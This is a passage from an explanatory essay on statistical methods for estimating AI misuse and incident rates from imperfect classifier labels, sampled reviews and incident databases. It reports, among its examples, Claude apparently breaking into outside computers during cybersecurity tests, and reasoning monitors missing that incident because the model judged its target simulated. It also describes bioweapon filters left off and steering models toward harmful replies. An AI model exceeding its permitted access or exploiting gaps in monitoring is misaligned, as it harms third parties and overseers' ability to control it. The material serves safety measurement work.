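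This measure doesn't carry over directly to yes-or-no labels, because two models that are both wrong always give the same wrong answer. For these labels, we need to know whether the models are wrong about the same records. Dell and Rambachan tested this with labels for the policy topics of the congressional bills described earlier and for the tone of speeches about immigration. They took human labels as the truth and measured how far each pair of label sets departed from conditional independence. When they gave the same model two prompts, the departure for the bills was three to six times the threshold for rejecting independence, and for the speeches it was eight to 20 times the threshold. Different models' errors were also strongly correlated.

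These multiples measure the strength of the evidence against independence, not the harm the dependence does, and they would grow with a larger sample. The test also assumes the human labels are correct. If the human annotator misread a sarcastic speech that every model understood, the test would count the models' agreement as a shared error. This may partly explain why the multiples are larger for speeches, since a speech's tone is more open to dispute than a bill's topic.

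Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what the dependence costs. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or neither. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = number of models / [1 + (number of models − 1) × average correlation]

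For the nine models this comes to 2.2, and adding more similar models could not raise it above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never have all been wrong. Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy lost to correlated errors. Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about, so panels may do better on clearer material, but misuse labels probably matter most in the unclear cases.

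### Bounds that don't need independence

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) considers labels from several models whose errors can be related in any way. Without further assumptions, any prevalence from 0 to 100 percent is consistent with the labels, however many models are used, because the models might give the same mix of answers for true cases as for non-cases.

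The labels become informative once the researcher has evidence of a minimum accuracy. Suppose a classifier's sensitivity is at least a and its specificity at least b. It flags at least a share a of the true cases, so the flagged share is at least a × prevalence. It can flag at most all of the true cases and a share 1 − b of the others. Rearranging these two limits gives

(flagged share + b − 1) / b ≤ prevalence ≤ flagged share / a

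In the running example, if sensitivity is at least 90 percent and specificity is at least 99 percent, the misuse rate is between 0.09 and 1.21 percent. The range is this wide because specificity could be as high as 100 percent, in which case every flag is correct. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives a single answer only because it treats both error rates as known exactly.

Chen and colleagues applied the bounds to 1,000 model-written responses, of which experts had judged 65 percent toxic. Three older models (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2) labelled the same responses. With cautious minimums estimated from the expert labels, the bounds put the toxic share between 47 and 74 percent. Both limits came from GPT-4, the most accurate of the three, so the other two models did not narrow the range. The range widened to between 31 and 79 percent when the bounds used only the number of models that flagged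 each response, and not which ones. A developer who uses several models should therefore store each one's answer separately.

The bounds still depend on a reference label, because someone has to decide which responses are toxic before anyone can measure a minimum sensitivity. Three human annotators also labelled the responses and put the toxic share at 54, 60 and 63 percent, all below the experts' final figure. A researcher who relied on only one of them would have treated that person's figure as the truth.

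Dell and Rambachan suggest that public benchmarks could supply the minimums when a researcher has no expert labels. The researcher could then report how much worse the models would have to perform on the new task before the conclusion changed. They concede that today's benchmarks mostly cover exams and coding, and accuracy on those is poor evidence of how well a model recognises manipulation.

### Writing a better rubric or reporting a range

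Dell and Rambachan prefer to put more work into the reference label. Experts draft a rubric, apply it, discuss the cases where they disagree, and revise the rubric until they are willing to defend it. They then label the random sample that the correction needs, which is small enough to label carefully.

This would help where the rubric is unclear. Sharma and colleagues published their full rubrics, so outsiders can see that "severe" reality distortion covers both confirming delusions and providing fabricated information. A reader who considers an invented citation much less serious than encouraging a delusion could split the category and get a lower rate of severe cases. The tracker's reviewers could also add their resolved disagreements to their instructions, then test whether two new reviewers agree more often on new incidents.

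It helps less when experts understand the rubric but hold different values, as the psychiatrists seem to have done. Someone then has to choose between them, and for safety data that is usually the company whose product the rubric measures. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, similarly argue that OpenAI's categories for ordinary use reflect the company's view of what matters. One category, "practical guidance", groups questions about symptoms with questions about religious practice.

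A developer could avoid the dispute by defining misuse as whatever a particular model flags with a particular prompt, so that the rate has no labelling error by definition. Dell and Rambachan object that researchers using different models would then be measuring different things, and that the definition would come into question again with each new model. The definition would also make the 1.089 percent rate in the running example correct, even though nine in ten of the flagged conversations are harmless by any expert's standard.

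The other reply is to report a range. If we assume that the screening and rating together catch at least half of the real cases of severe reality distortion, the true rate is at most 0.076 percent / 0.5, or about 0.15 percent, however many of the flags are false. Without a reliable minimum for specificity, the lower bound is zero. The finding that severe cases are rare therefore holds up fairly well, but the number of people affected is very uncertain. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases a day, whereas this range allows anywhere from zero to 152,000.

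That range covers only errors relative to one rubric. To show how much the choice of rubric matters, a developer could have experts with different standards label the same random sample and publish a corrected rate for each. In the running example, these would be 0.1 and 0.2 percent. Suppose clear misuse then doubles and the number of borderline cases stays the same. Both rates would rise by 0.1 percentage points, but the first expert's would double, from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, while the second's would rise by half, from 0.2 to 0.3 percent.

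## Rare events and records that nobody checks

Reviewers of safety logs usually read only the conversations that the classifier flagged. This is an efficient way to find misuse, but it gives the developer no direct evidence of what the classifier misses. Reading a few thousand unflagged conversations as well adds very little, because misuse is so rare.

### Verification bias

Medical researchers faced this problem long before AI developers did. Doctors recommend a prostate biopsy only to men whose blood level of prostate-specific antigen is above a threshold. As *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* points out, they therefore know little about how many men below the threshold have cancer. Begg and Greenes described the resulting error, now called verification bias, in 1983.

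Suppose reviewers read all 10,890 flagged conversations in the running example and find 900 cases of misuse. They correctly measure precision at 8.3 percent. But if they also calculate sensitivity and specificity from these conversations alone, they get a sensitivity of 100 percent and a specificity of zero, because the classifier had flagged every conversation they read. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same pattern in medical imaging, where checking only the positive results makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low.

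A team could easily believe the sensitivity, though nobody would believe a specificity of zero. The flags would look exactly the same if the log contained 10,000 cases of misuse and the classifier had caught 900 of them, so reading the flags more carefully would not reveal the difference.

Even the precision figure depends on how reviewers choose what to read. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, precision is unbiased if the decision to check a case depends only on the test result, but not if it also depends on other information about the patient. Reviewers short of time may read the highest-scoring conversations first. In the earlier three-band version of the example, 600 of the 1,599 conversations in the high band are misuse. Reviewers who read only that band would measure a precision of 38 percent instead of 8 percent.

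Begg and Greenes also proposed a correction. The team reads some unflagged conversations as well, and assumes that the share of misuse among them holds for all the unflagged ones:

estimated sensitivity = cases caught / (cases caught + share of misuse in checked unflagged records × number of unflagged records)

This works well when the classifier misses many cases. In the running example, it misses only 100 cases of misuse among 989,110 unflagged conversations. If the team reads 1,000 of these conversations at random and finds no misuse, the estimated sensitivity is 100 percent. If it finds one case, that case counts as about 989 missed cases, and the estimate drops to 48 percent. Two cases would give 31 percent. Such corrections are inadequate when there are few missed cases to find, because no possible result is close to the true 90 percent.

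### How much reading it takes

A random sample of the whole log has a similar problem. If the team reads 2,000 conversations, the sample will contain two cases of misuse on average, and about one time in seven it will contain none. Even if it contains exactly two, the 95 percent confidence interval for the whole log runs from about 120 cases to 3,600. The uncertainty depends almost entirely on the number of cases found. To estimate the misuse rate to within 20 percent of its value, the team would need to find about 96 cases, which would mean reading about 96,000 conversations.

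When a team finds no cases in n randomly chosen records, it can use the rule of three, which puts the true share below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. For 1,000 unflagged conversations, the limit is 0.3 percent. Across all 989,110 unflagged conversations, that would be up to about 2,970 missed cases, compared with the 900 that the classifier caught. The table shows how the limit falls as the team reads more.

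| Unflagged conversations read, no misuse found | Most missed cases (95% confidence) | Lowest possible sensitivity | Chance of finding none if 100 were missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,970 | 23% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 297 | 75% | 36% |
| 30,000 | 99 | 90% | 5% |

The team can't count on getting the result in the last row, because 30,000 unflagged conversations would contain about three of the 100 missed cases on average. Finding three would put sensitivity between 76 and 98 percent. Reading all 30,000 conversations would take 1,000 hours at two minutes each.

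### Anthropic's review of contractor conversations

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap of this kind in its own records. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company pays people through outside vendors to chat with its models and rate the replies. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that should block help with biological weapons did not run on this traffic. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so there were no flags to review.

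Anthropic then went back to the raw transcripts and prompted Claude Sonnet 5 to flag harmful biological content in everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get a model to misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. The Next Web's account doesn't mention any sample of unflagged transcripts.

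The review is good evidence against widespread, open misuse. How strong it is depends on Sonnet 5's sensitivity, which the account doesn't give. Suppose the model would flag each real case with the same probability, independently of the others. If it had a sensitivity of 90 percent and there had been two real cases outside red-teaming, it would almost certainly have flagged at least one. More generally, with 95 percent confidence,

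most cases consistent with no true flags = log(0.05) / log(1 − sensitivity)

This gives one case at a sensitivity of 90 percent, four at 50 percent and 13 at 20 percent. Even at 1 percent, it gives only 298 cases among 133 million exchanges.

The weakest assumption is that the misses are independent. Someone trying to build a weapon might split the work into questions that each look harmless, and Sonnet 5 could miss all of them for the same reason. The review can't rule out that a few careful people are doing this, which is the main concern with biological weapons.

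Anthropic acknowledged that a threat actor could probably have got hired by one of its vendors during this period, and that a red-teaming job would have been enough. Yet staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts. If none of the 30 was concerning, as many as 34 of the 378 could still have been. Reading all of them might still have missed a malicious red-teamer, whose conversations could look just like the assigned work.

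Sampling the unflagged exchanges at random would have helped very little. If staff had read 10,000 and found no misuse, there could still have been up to about 40,000 cases, by the rule of three. Measuring Sonnet 5's sensitivity would have been more useful. If the vendors' red-teaming records show which exercises involved biological weapons, Anthropic could estimate sensitivity by counting how many of those the model flagged. The estimate would apply best to misuse as open as the red-teamers' requests.

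### When a system flags nothing

A system may raise no flags because nothing went wrong or because it can't detect what went wrong. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a chatbot that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. A program generated test conversations with five to nine customer turns, a language model judged each conversation, and an automatic gate decided whether it passed. People then read the full transcripts.

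In one batch, the readers found nine recurring problems, of which the gate had caught two (22 percent, 95 percent confidence interval 6 to 55). In a larger batch of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 defects, but the gate had passed every conversation. Pooled across batches, the gate caught about 18 percent of recurring problems, though this figure is rough because the batches count different things. The test program also favoured complicated orders, which the gate handled worst.

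Zhang and colleagues then considered the Rogan–Gladen correction for the batch with no flags. When the apparent prevalence is zero, the formula can't give an estimate above zero, whatever the sensitivity. They conclude that a gate that flags nothing provides no information about the true rate, which is true of their gate but too strong as a general rule. If a gate is known to catch 20 percent of defective conversations and flags none out of 100, it would flag at most about 3 percent in the long run, so at most about 15 percent are defective. This limit disappears only when the sensitivity may be zero.

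For this gate it was effectively zero, because nobody had connected the gate to the judge's quality scores. A conversation failed only if the chatbot crashed, did not reply or broke a fixed rule. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described problems with confirming an order or the contents of the cart. The scoring form had no category for such problems, so the judge scored 113 of them under "brand voice", and the gate ignored them all. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many of the notes were false alarms.

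The low detection rate therefore describes the whole system, and a more capable judge would not have raised it. A safety team should measure sensitivity at the point where cases enter the published count, for example by sending known cases through the entire system. Such a test would also have exposed the gap in Anthropic's contractor traffic, where the classifiers were not running.

Human readers miss cases too. In another of Zhang and colleagues' checks, two people separately read the same 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine, and they agreed on eight of these. Seven of the eight disagreements were real defects that one reader had missed. If reviewers catch only half of the misuse they read, finding none in 1,000 unflagged conversations is compatible with about 5,900 missed cases instead of 2,970.

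### Reading more where cases are likely

A team can get more from the same amount of reading by giving some records a higher chance of being chosen than others, as long as it knows each record's chance. Each case the team finds then counts as 1 divided by that record's chance, as in the earlier correction for checked samples.

In stratified sampling, the team divides the log into groups and draws a random sample from each. The obvious groups are flagged and unflagged conversations. The team could also use a second model to pick out the unflagged conversations that look riskiest. Suppose this model selects 20,000 conversations containing 80 of the 100 missed cases, leaving the other 20 among the remaining 969,110. The table compares four ways to allocate 3,500 readings when the true number of misuse conversations is 1,000.

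| Conversations read | Standard error of the estimate | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 3,500 from the whole log | 534 | none |
| 500 flagged, 3,000 unflagged | 224 | none |
| 500 flagged, 670 risky unflagged, 2,330 other unflagged | 167 | none |
| 500 flagged, 3,000 risky unflagged | 133 | 20 too low |

The third plan is as precise as a random sample about ten times as large. Most of the gain comes from the flagged conversations, because reading 500 of them is enough to estimate the number of caught cases (900) with a standard error of about 130.

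The missed cases are still hard to count. Nineteen times out of 20, the sample of 2,330 low-risk conversations will contain no misuse, and the estimate will leave out the 20 cases in the low-risk group. The other time, the sample will contain one case, which will add 416 to the estimate. The estimate is right on average only because these underestimates and overestimates balance. When the team finds no misuse in the sample, it should report the rule-of-three upper limit, about 1,250 cases.

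Importance sampling extends this idea by giving each record its own chance of being checked, usually based on a model's score. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine it with stratified sampling to estimate how often a classifier is wrong. They divide the records into groups, allocate checks in proportion to group size, and give suspicious records within each group a higher chance of being checked.

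On a set of handwritten digits where the classifier was wrong 1 percent of the time, each check was as useful as about nine random ones. The gain was much smaller on other data. With 50 checks on breast cancer records, each check under the combined method was as useful as 1.65 random ones, while importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling. On another set of digits, each check was as useful as 3.4 random ones with importance sampling alone, but only 2.2 with the combined method.

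The outcome depends on whether the scores identify the errors. They are a poor guide to a classifier's confident mistakes, just as disagreement between models is a poor guide to errors the models share. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro also assume that whoever checks a record always labels it correctly.

### Why filters break the correction

The fourth plan in the table works like a keyword filter. It has the smallest standard error, and in this example its estimate would usually be closest to the truth. But the team would see the same results if the other 969,110 conversations contained 2,000 cases instead of 20. Weighting can't account for those missed cases, because a conversation that the filter excludes has no chance of being checked. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Measurement with Validation Samples*, point out that a language model's errors plausibly depend on the words in a text, so texts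 without the keywords may have different errors from texts with them.

A filtered estimate can still serve as a minimum. To estimate a maximum, the team has to let some randomly chosen records bypass the filter, as Sharma and colleagues did when they tested their screening model on 5,000 conversations.

Anthropic (2026) ran into this problem when it looked for cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. It used an AI agent to search for transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, scanned the roughly 141,000 selected, and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, and Anthropic discovered that set only while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Anthropic had not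 noticed any of the unintended internet access until events at OpenAI prompted a large review.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out the 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This filter is easier to justify than most because a model can hardly attack a website without an address appearing somewhere in the transcript, whereas misuse by users has no such marker.

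Finding all four known incidents is weaker evidence than it seems. A search that catches only half of all incidents would find all four about 6 percent of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. The second stage can also miss cases. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, they missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the target was simulated. Claude could also have reviewed a random million of the 472 million transcripts that the filter excluded, but even if it had found no incidents, the excluded transcripts could still have contained about 1,400.

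### Making failures more common

A developer who studies a model's own behaviour has another option, because it can generate as many replies as it likes and can change the model that writes them. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate how often a model gives a harmful reply to a particular prompt. They proceed as follows:

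1. Make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with harmful replies.
2. Sample replies from the unsafe version, and have a judge model label each one.
3. Weight each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the unsafe version.
4. Add up the weights and divide by the number of replies sampled.

For example, suppose that 20 percent of the unsafe version's replies are harmful, and that the original model is 2,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimated rate for the original model is 0.2 / 2,000, or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues estimated rates of about this size from 500 replies. A sample of 500 replies from the original model would usually contain no harmful ones. Overall, their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling.

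The result is still an apparent prevalence, since it estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's replies. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with direct counts from 10,000 replies per prompt, but the same judge labelled both, so the agreement doesn't show how often the judge is wrong. They acknowledge that the judge is fallible.

Even a very small error rate in the judge matters when it checks many replies. With one reply to each of 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of them. With 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63 percent of requests, even if the model never misbehaved. However, the figure for another model, Olmo-3-7B, was only 18 percent. If false flags are spread evenly across requests,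 the judge wrongly flags at most about one in 50,000 of that model's replies. The judge may do worse on other models, but false flags probably don't fully explain Llama's figure.

These rates also apply only to the prompts tested. When Angell and colleagues reworded the requests without trying to trick the model, the chance of a harmful reply could change by several orders of magnitude. Estimating the rate for a whole product would require a realistic sample of what users ask.

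Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, address the same problem for models given extra safety training. They argue that an evaluation with no failures should not be treated as a measured failure rate. In one study they cite, a model misgraded nothing in 2,800 trials, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about one in 930.

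They compare the model before and after safety training, and push it back past its starting point until failures are common. They then measure the failure rate there and how quickly it changes as the push gets weaker:

log(target rate) = log(amplified rate) − distance back to the target × slope

The slope comes from how the probability of each sampled failure changes with the size of the push, so one batch of about 1,000 labelled replies is enough. In the main example, a model was supposed to compare passwords securely and failed to do so in 124 of 1,024 amplified replies. In 37 of 41 tests on code written by one small model, the estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count, for rates as low as about one in 100,000.

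The formula assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes at a steady pace all the way back to the unamplified model. Reweighting the same replies, as Angell and colleagues do, avoids this assumption but counts only the kinds of failure that the amplified model produces. In one test, none of the faulty programs from the direct count appeared in the amplified batch, and reweighting gave an estimate of about 1 percent of the true rate. The extrapolated estimate was only 31 percent too high. In other tests, however, extrapolation gave estimates that were five times too high or eight times too low.

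Reichherzer and colleagues could label failures with a parser or by running the code, which is close to having reference labels. For deception or dangerous advice, a language model usually has to act as the judge. Amplification could reduce the work of checking that judge's sensitivity, because people can find many failures in 1,000 amplified replies and see which ones the judge missed. It helps much less with false positives. Measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 still requires a judge that wrongly flags far fewer than one in 100,000 of the original model's harmless replies.

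Neither method applies directly to a log of conversations, because neither can make users misuse a product more often. A developer can instead plant known cases of misuse. If testers write 500 misuse conversations and the classifier flags 450, its sensitivity on them is 90 percent, give or take about three points. This takes far less work than reading 30,000 unflagged conversations, but the estimate is accurate for real misuse only if the classifier catches it as often as the testers' versions. The classifier may also be most likely to miss the kinds of misuse that the testers didn't think of.

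## From labelled reports to counts of incidents and misuse

The methods so far start from existing records, even if nobody has read them. Counts of AI incidents have a further problem because much of the harm is never recorded. A tracker that labelled every news report perfectly would still miss incidents that never reached the news.

### From an event to a database entry

An incident has to pass through several stages before it appears in a count. Someone has to notice the harm and connect it with AI, and then tell a journalist, a court or the company. A database has to collect the resulting report, and an editor or a model has to classify it as an incident. If several reports describe the same event, someone also has to merge them. Leaving aside entries that are simply wrong,

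recorded count = incidents × share noticed × share of those reported × share of those collected × share of those classified as incidents × entries per incident

Suppose each of the 1,000 misuse conversations in the running example harms someone, and the same number happen in the next period. The only change is that journalists become more interested in AI, so the share of noticed incidents they report rises from 50 to 75 percent.

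| Stage | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happen | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Someone notices the harm (20%) | 200 | 200 |
| A news outlet reports it (50%, then 75%) | 100 | 150 |
| The database collects the report (80%) | 80 | 120 |
| The classifier recognises an incident (90%) | 72 | 108 |
| Entries after imperfect merging (1.25 per incident) | 90 | 135 |

The count rises by 50 percent although nothing has become more harmful.

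The economists' corrections can fix errors in the last two stages. If people check a random sample of everything the database collected, including reports the classifier rejected, they can work out that it had reports of 80 incidents in the first period and 120 in the second. But the corrected counts still show a 50 percent rise. The other 920 and 880 incidents are not in the database, so no sample of it can include them.

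Selective recording also changes the mix of incidents in a database. If a database records half of 100 severe incidents and 5 percent of 900 mild ones, severe incidents will make up more than half of its entries but only a tenth of all incidents. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that databases built from news over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow, diffuse harm.

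They recommend studying trends, because biases that stay the same cancel out when an analyst compares two periods. If the database always records 9 percent of incidents, its entries will double when incidents double, so the percentage change will be right, but the increase in the number of entries will be far too small. A constant number of false positives, like the bathroom scale's error, cancels out of a difference but not out of a ratio. A count with both problems shows only the direction of change, and even that is unreliable if the share of incidents that people report is changing.

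### How two databases collect and classify incidents

MIT's tracker uses a language model to label entries from the AI Incident Database, which itself relies on human editors. According to the database, some of its early cases came from Google searches in which someone opened the promising links on the first three pages of results. People now submit reports, and editors apply five tests set out in the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). The tests require a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, some harm or near harm, and adequate evidence. For the causal test, editors consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

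Editors add a second news story or a lawsuit about the same event to the existing entry as another report. They may record a coordinated campaign as one incident, and may add separate entries for parts that are useful to look up on their own. They usually exclude statistical studies that don't identify particular events. These rules are sensible for an archive, but they mean that the amount of harm varies between entries. Mengesha and colleagues found that some entries cover hundreds of instances of the same harm and others only one.

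The totals can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. The AI Incident Database's editors apply a "growing rule set", and merging duplicate names for a company can change its total. Editors date an incident by when the harm happened if they can, so counts for recent months will keep rising as late reports arrive. An analyst who compares last month with the same month two years ago may therefore see a fall that later disappears. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that some uncertainty will remain however careful the editors are, because reports often leave the cause, the extent of the harm or the technical details unclear.

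The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a largely automated monitor. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes these steps:

1. Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into an "event". The monitor takes the events tagged with AI-related concepts, about 1,000 a day.
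2. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, reads a summary of each event and removes those that seem unrelated to AI harm. The larger GPT-4o then classifies the rest as incidents (actual harm), hazards (potential harm) or unrelated.
3. The same models classify the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label among them.
4. Another model, o3-mini, compares each new event with the ten most similar existing entries and decides whether to merge them.

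About 10 events a day enter the monitor, though the same document gives an average of 30 elsewhere. With 10 entries from 1,000 events, a small error rate matters as much as it does for misuse. If the models wrongly accepted 0.5 percent of the unrelated events, about half of the entries would be false. The monitor also counts hazards, so its combined total isn't a count of harm even if every label is right.

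The monitor can also fail to merge articles about the same event. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A lawsuit filed a year after a death could become a second entry, whereas the AI Incident Database would add it to the entry for the death. The OECD also replaced its older machine-learning methods with language models in November 2024 and has been relabelling its earlier entries. Until that work is finished, a change in the counts around that date could come from the new method.

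In a case study, Mengesha and colleagues looked for cases in the United States in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, a nearly tenfold rise. After they removed duplicates and general stories about how chatbots behave, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

In the AI Incident Database, matching entries rose from two to 12. But when a language model was used to estimate how many instances of harm each entry described, the total rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of that total came from two entries, one about an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts and one about chatbot personas on several platforms. Counting entries therefore gives a sixfold increase, while counting estimated instances of harm gives an increase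 of at least 5,000-fold.

The OECD's own study of its data, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, is more careful about what the entries measure. It groups the reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. A theme's share can fall while its incidents become more common, if coverage of the other themes grows faster.

### Estimating the incidents that neither database has

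Capture-recapture is a method for estimating how many cases are missing from incomplete lists. Ecologists use it to count fish: they catch some, mark and release them, then catch another batch and see what share of it is marked. With two databases A and B, being in A serves as the mark. If B's entries are no more or less likely than other incidents to be in A, then the share of B's entries that are also in A estimates the share of all incidents that A has recorded. This gives

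estimated total = incidents in A × incidents in B / incidents in both

Suppose 1,000 incidents happen. Database A records 200 of them and database B records 150, and being in A doesn't change an incident's chance of being in B. A has recorded a fifth of all incidents, so it should also have about a fifth of B's, which is 30. The formula then gives 200 × 150 / 30, or 1,000, although the two databases together contain only 320 different incidents.

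Now suppose both databases rely on the news and only 300 of the 1,000 incidents get any coverage. A still records 200 and B still records 150, but all of them come from the same 300. A has two thirds of the reported incidents, so it will also have about two thirds of B's, or 100. The formula gives 200 × 150 / 100, or 300, which is the number of incidents that reached the news and leaves out the other 700. If both databases are also more likely to include the most prominent stories, the overlap will be even larger. With an overlap of 120, the estimate falls to 250.

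The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both draw on news reports, so capture-recapture would at best estimate the number of incidents in the news. An analyst must also recognise when two entries describe the same incident. Overlooking a quarter of the 100 matches in the example would raise the estimate from 300 to 400, and such mistakes are likely because the databases differ so much in what they count as a single incident. Statistical models for three or more lists can allow for some dependence between the lists, but they can't estimate the number of incidents that had no chance of appearing on any of them.

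A source that doesn't depend on journalists, such as hospital records, would help much more than another news database. Few such sources exist for AI. When CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed the field in 2024, it found only two organisations actively collecting AI incidents, and both relied on reports from the public, journalists and watchdog groups. The OECD plans to add court rulings, regulators' decisions and an open submission form to its monitor.

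### Separating more harm from more use

Even a complete count would not show whether AI had become more dangerous, because incidents also increase when more people use it. Mengesha and colleagues therefore split the number of incidents into exposure (the opportunities for harm) and harm per exposure, and estimate the two separately.

For chatbots and self-harm, they estimated exposure from OpenAI's report that about 0.15 percent of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this figure to all American chatbot users and estimated 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then multiplied by the share of replies that OpenAI had judged undesirable, which they put at 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent after that. This gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and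 4 million in 2025, a rise of about 70 percent, though the share of these conversations that were harmful fell from 60 to 33 percent.

The conclusion that chatbots became safer per conversation depends almost entirely on OpenAI's labels. The 0.15 percent cancels out when harm is calculated per conversation, leaving OpenAI's share of undesirable replies averaged over the year. OpenAI measured that share on challenging conversations, so 60 percent is probably too high for ordinary ones, and the figures in the millions may also be much too high. The direction of change is more robust. If all other companies' chatbots had stayed at 60 percent and handled 40 percent of the conversations in 2025, the overall share would still have fallen to 44 percent.

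Mengesha and colleagues also ran a simulation with rough allowances for uncertainty. It gave a 59 percent probability that use rose while harm per use fell, a 10 percent probability that both rose, and a 32 percent probability that the data were inconclusive. This result seems reasonable and is far less alarming than the raw counts. Atherton and McGregor similarly advise researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure.

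### What company figures count

Companies can see harm that never reaches the news, but their published figures mostly count the actions they took in response. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026. The company banned 1.45 million in the previous six months. This nearly eightfold increase could come from more users, better detection, stricter enforcement or a few groups that opened accounts in bulk. Anthropic may also ban accounts for breaking its commercial terms or for using Claude from a country it doesn't serve, so a banned account isn't necessarily a case of misuse.

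Appeals might seem to offer a check on the bans.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

If the appealed bans were a random sample, about 1.2 million of the 11.4 million would have been mistakes. But users decide whether to appeal, and someone wrongly banned has more reason to do so than a spammer with hundreds of accounts, so 1.2 million may be much too high. The share of successful appeals tripled, which could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it reviewed appeals more generously. Appeals also don't measure how many violators Anthropic failed to ban, because only banned users can appeal.

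Anthropic's reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children are easier to interpret, because it separates them by how it found the material. Of the 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, 2,018 came from its classifier, 12,614 were matches with known abuse images and 193 concerned other offences such as grooming, which leaves 254 unexplained. For the previous six months, Anthropic instead counted 5,005 "pieces of content". A single report can cover several files, so the difference between the two totals doesn't measure how much reporting increased. Both totals cover only material that Anthropic detected, mainly in files that users uploaded to its products.

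### Conversations that companies release

Some companies also publish studies of users' conversations or share the conversations with researchers, but they often remove some conversations first. Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* describes the AI Observatory, a project that gathered 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets to provide an independent comparison. The conversations came from about 5,000 people who had agreed to share them, and involved 52 models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Anka Reuel, who co-leads the project, told Guo that there was no independent source to corroborate the companies' reports.

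Removing conversations can hide most of what a safety researcher wants to measure. Suppose a company drops half of its conversations and finds misuse in 0.1 percent of the rest. If misuse is ten times as common in the dropped conversations, the overall rate is 0.55 percent. If the researcher knows nothing about the dropped conversations, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.05 to 50 percent. Correcting the classifier's errors on the remaining half wouldn't narrow this range.

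Deep Ganguli, who leads Anthropic's societal impacts team, told Axios for *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) that the company started with about a million conversations and kept only those about work. This filter makes sense for an index of AI's role in the economy, but it would exclude a person who uses Claude to harass a former partner.

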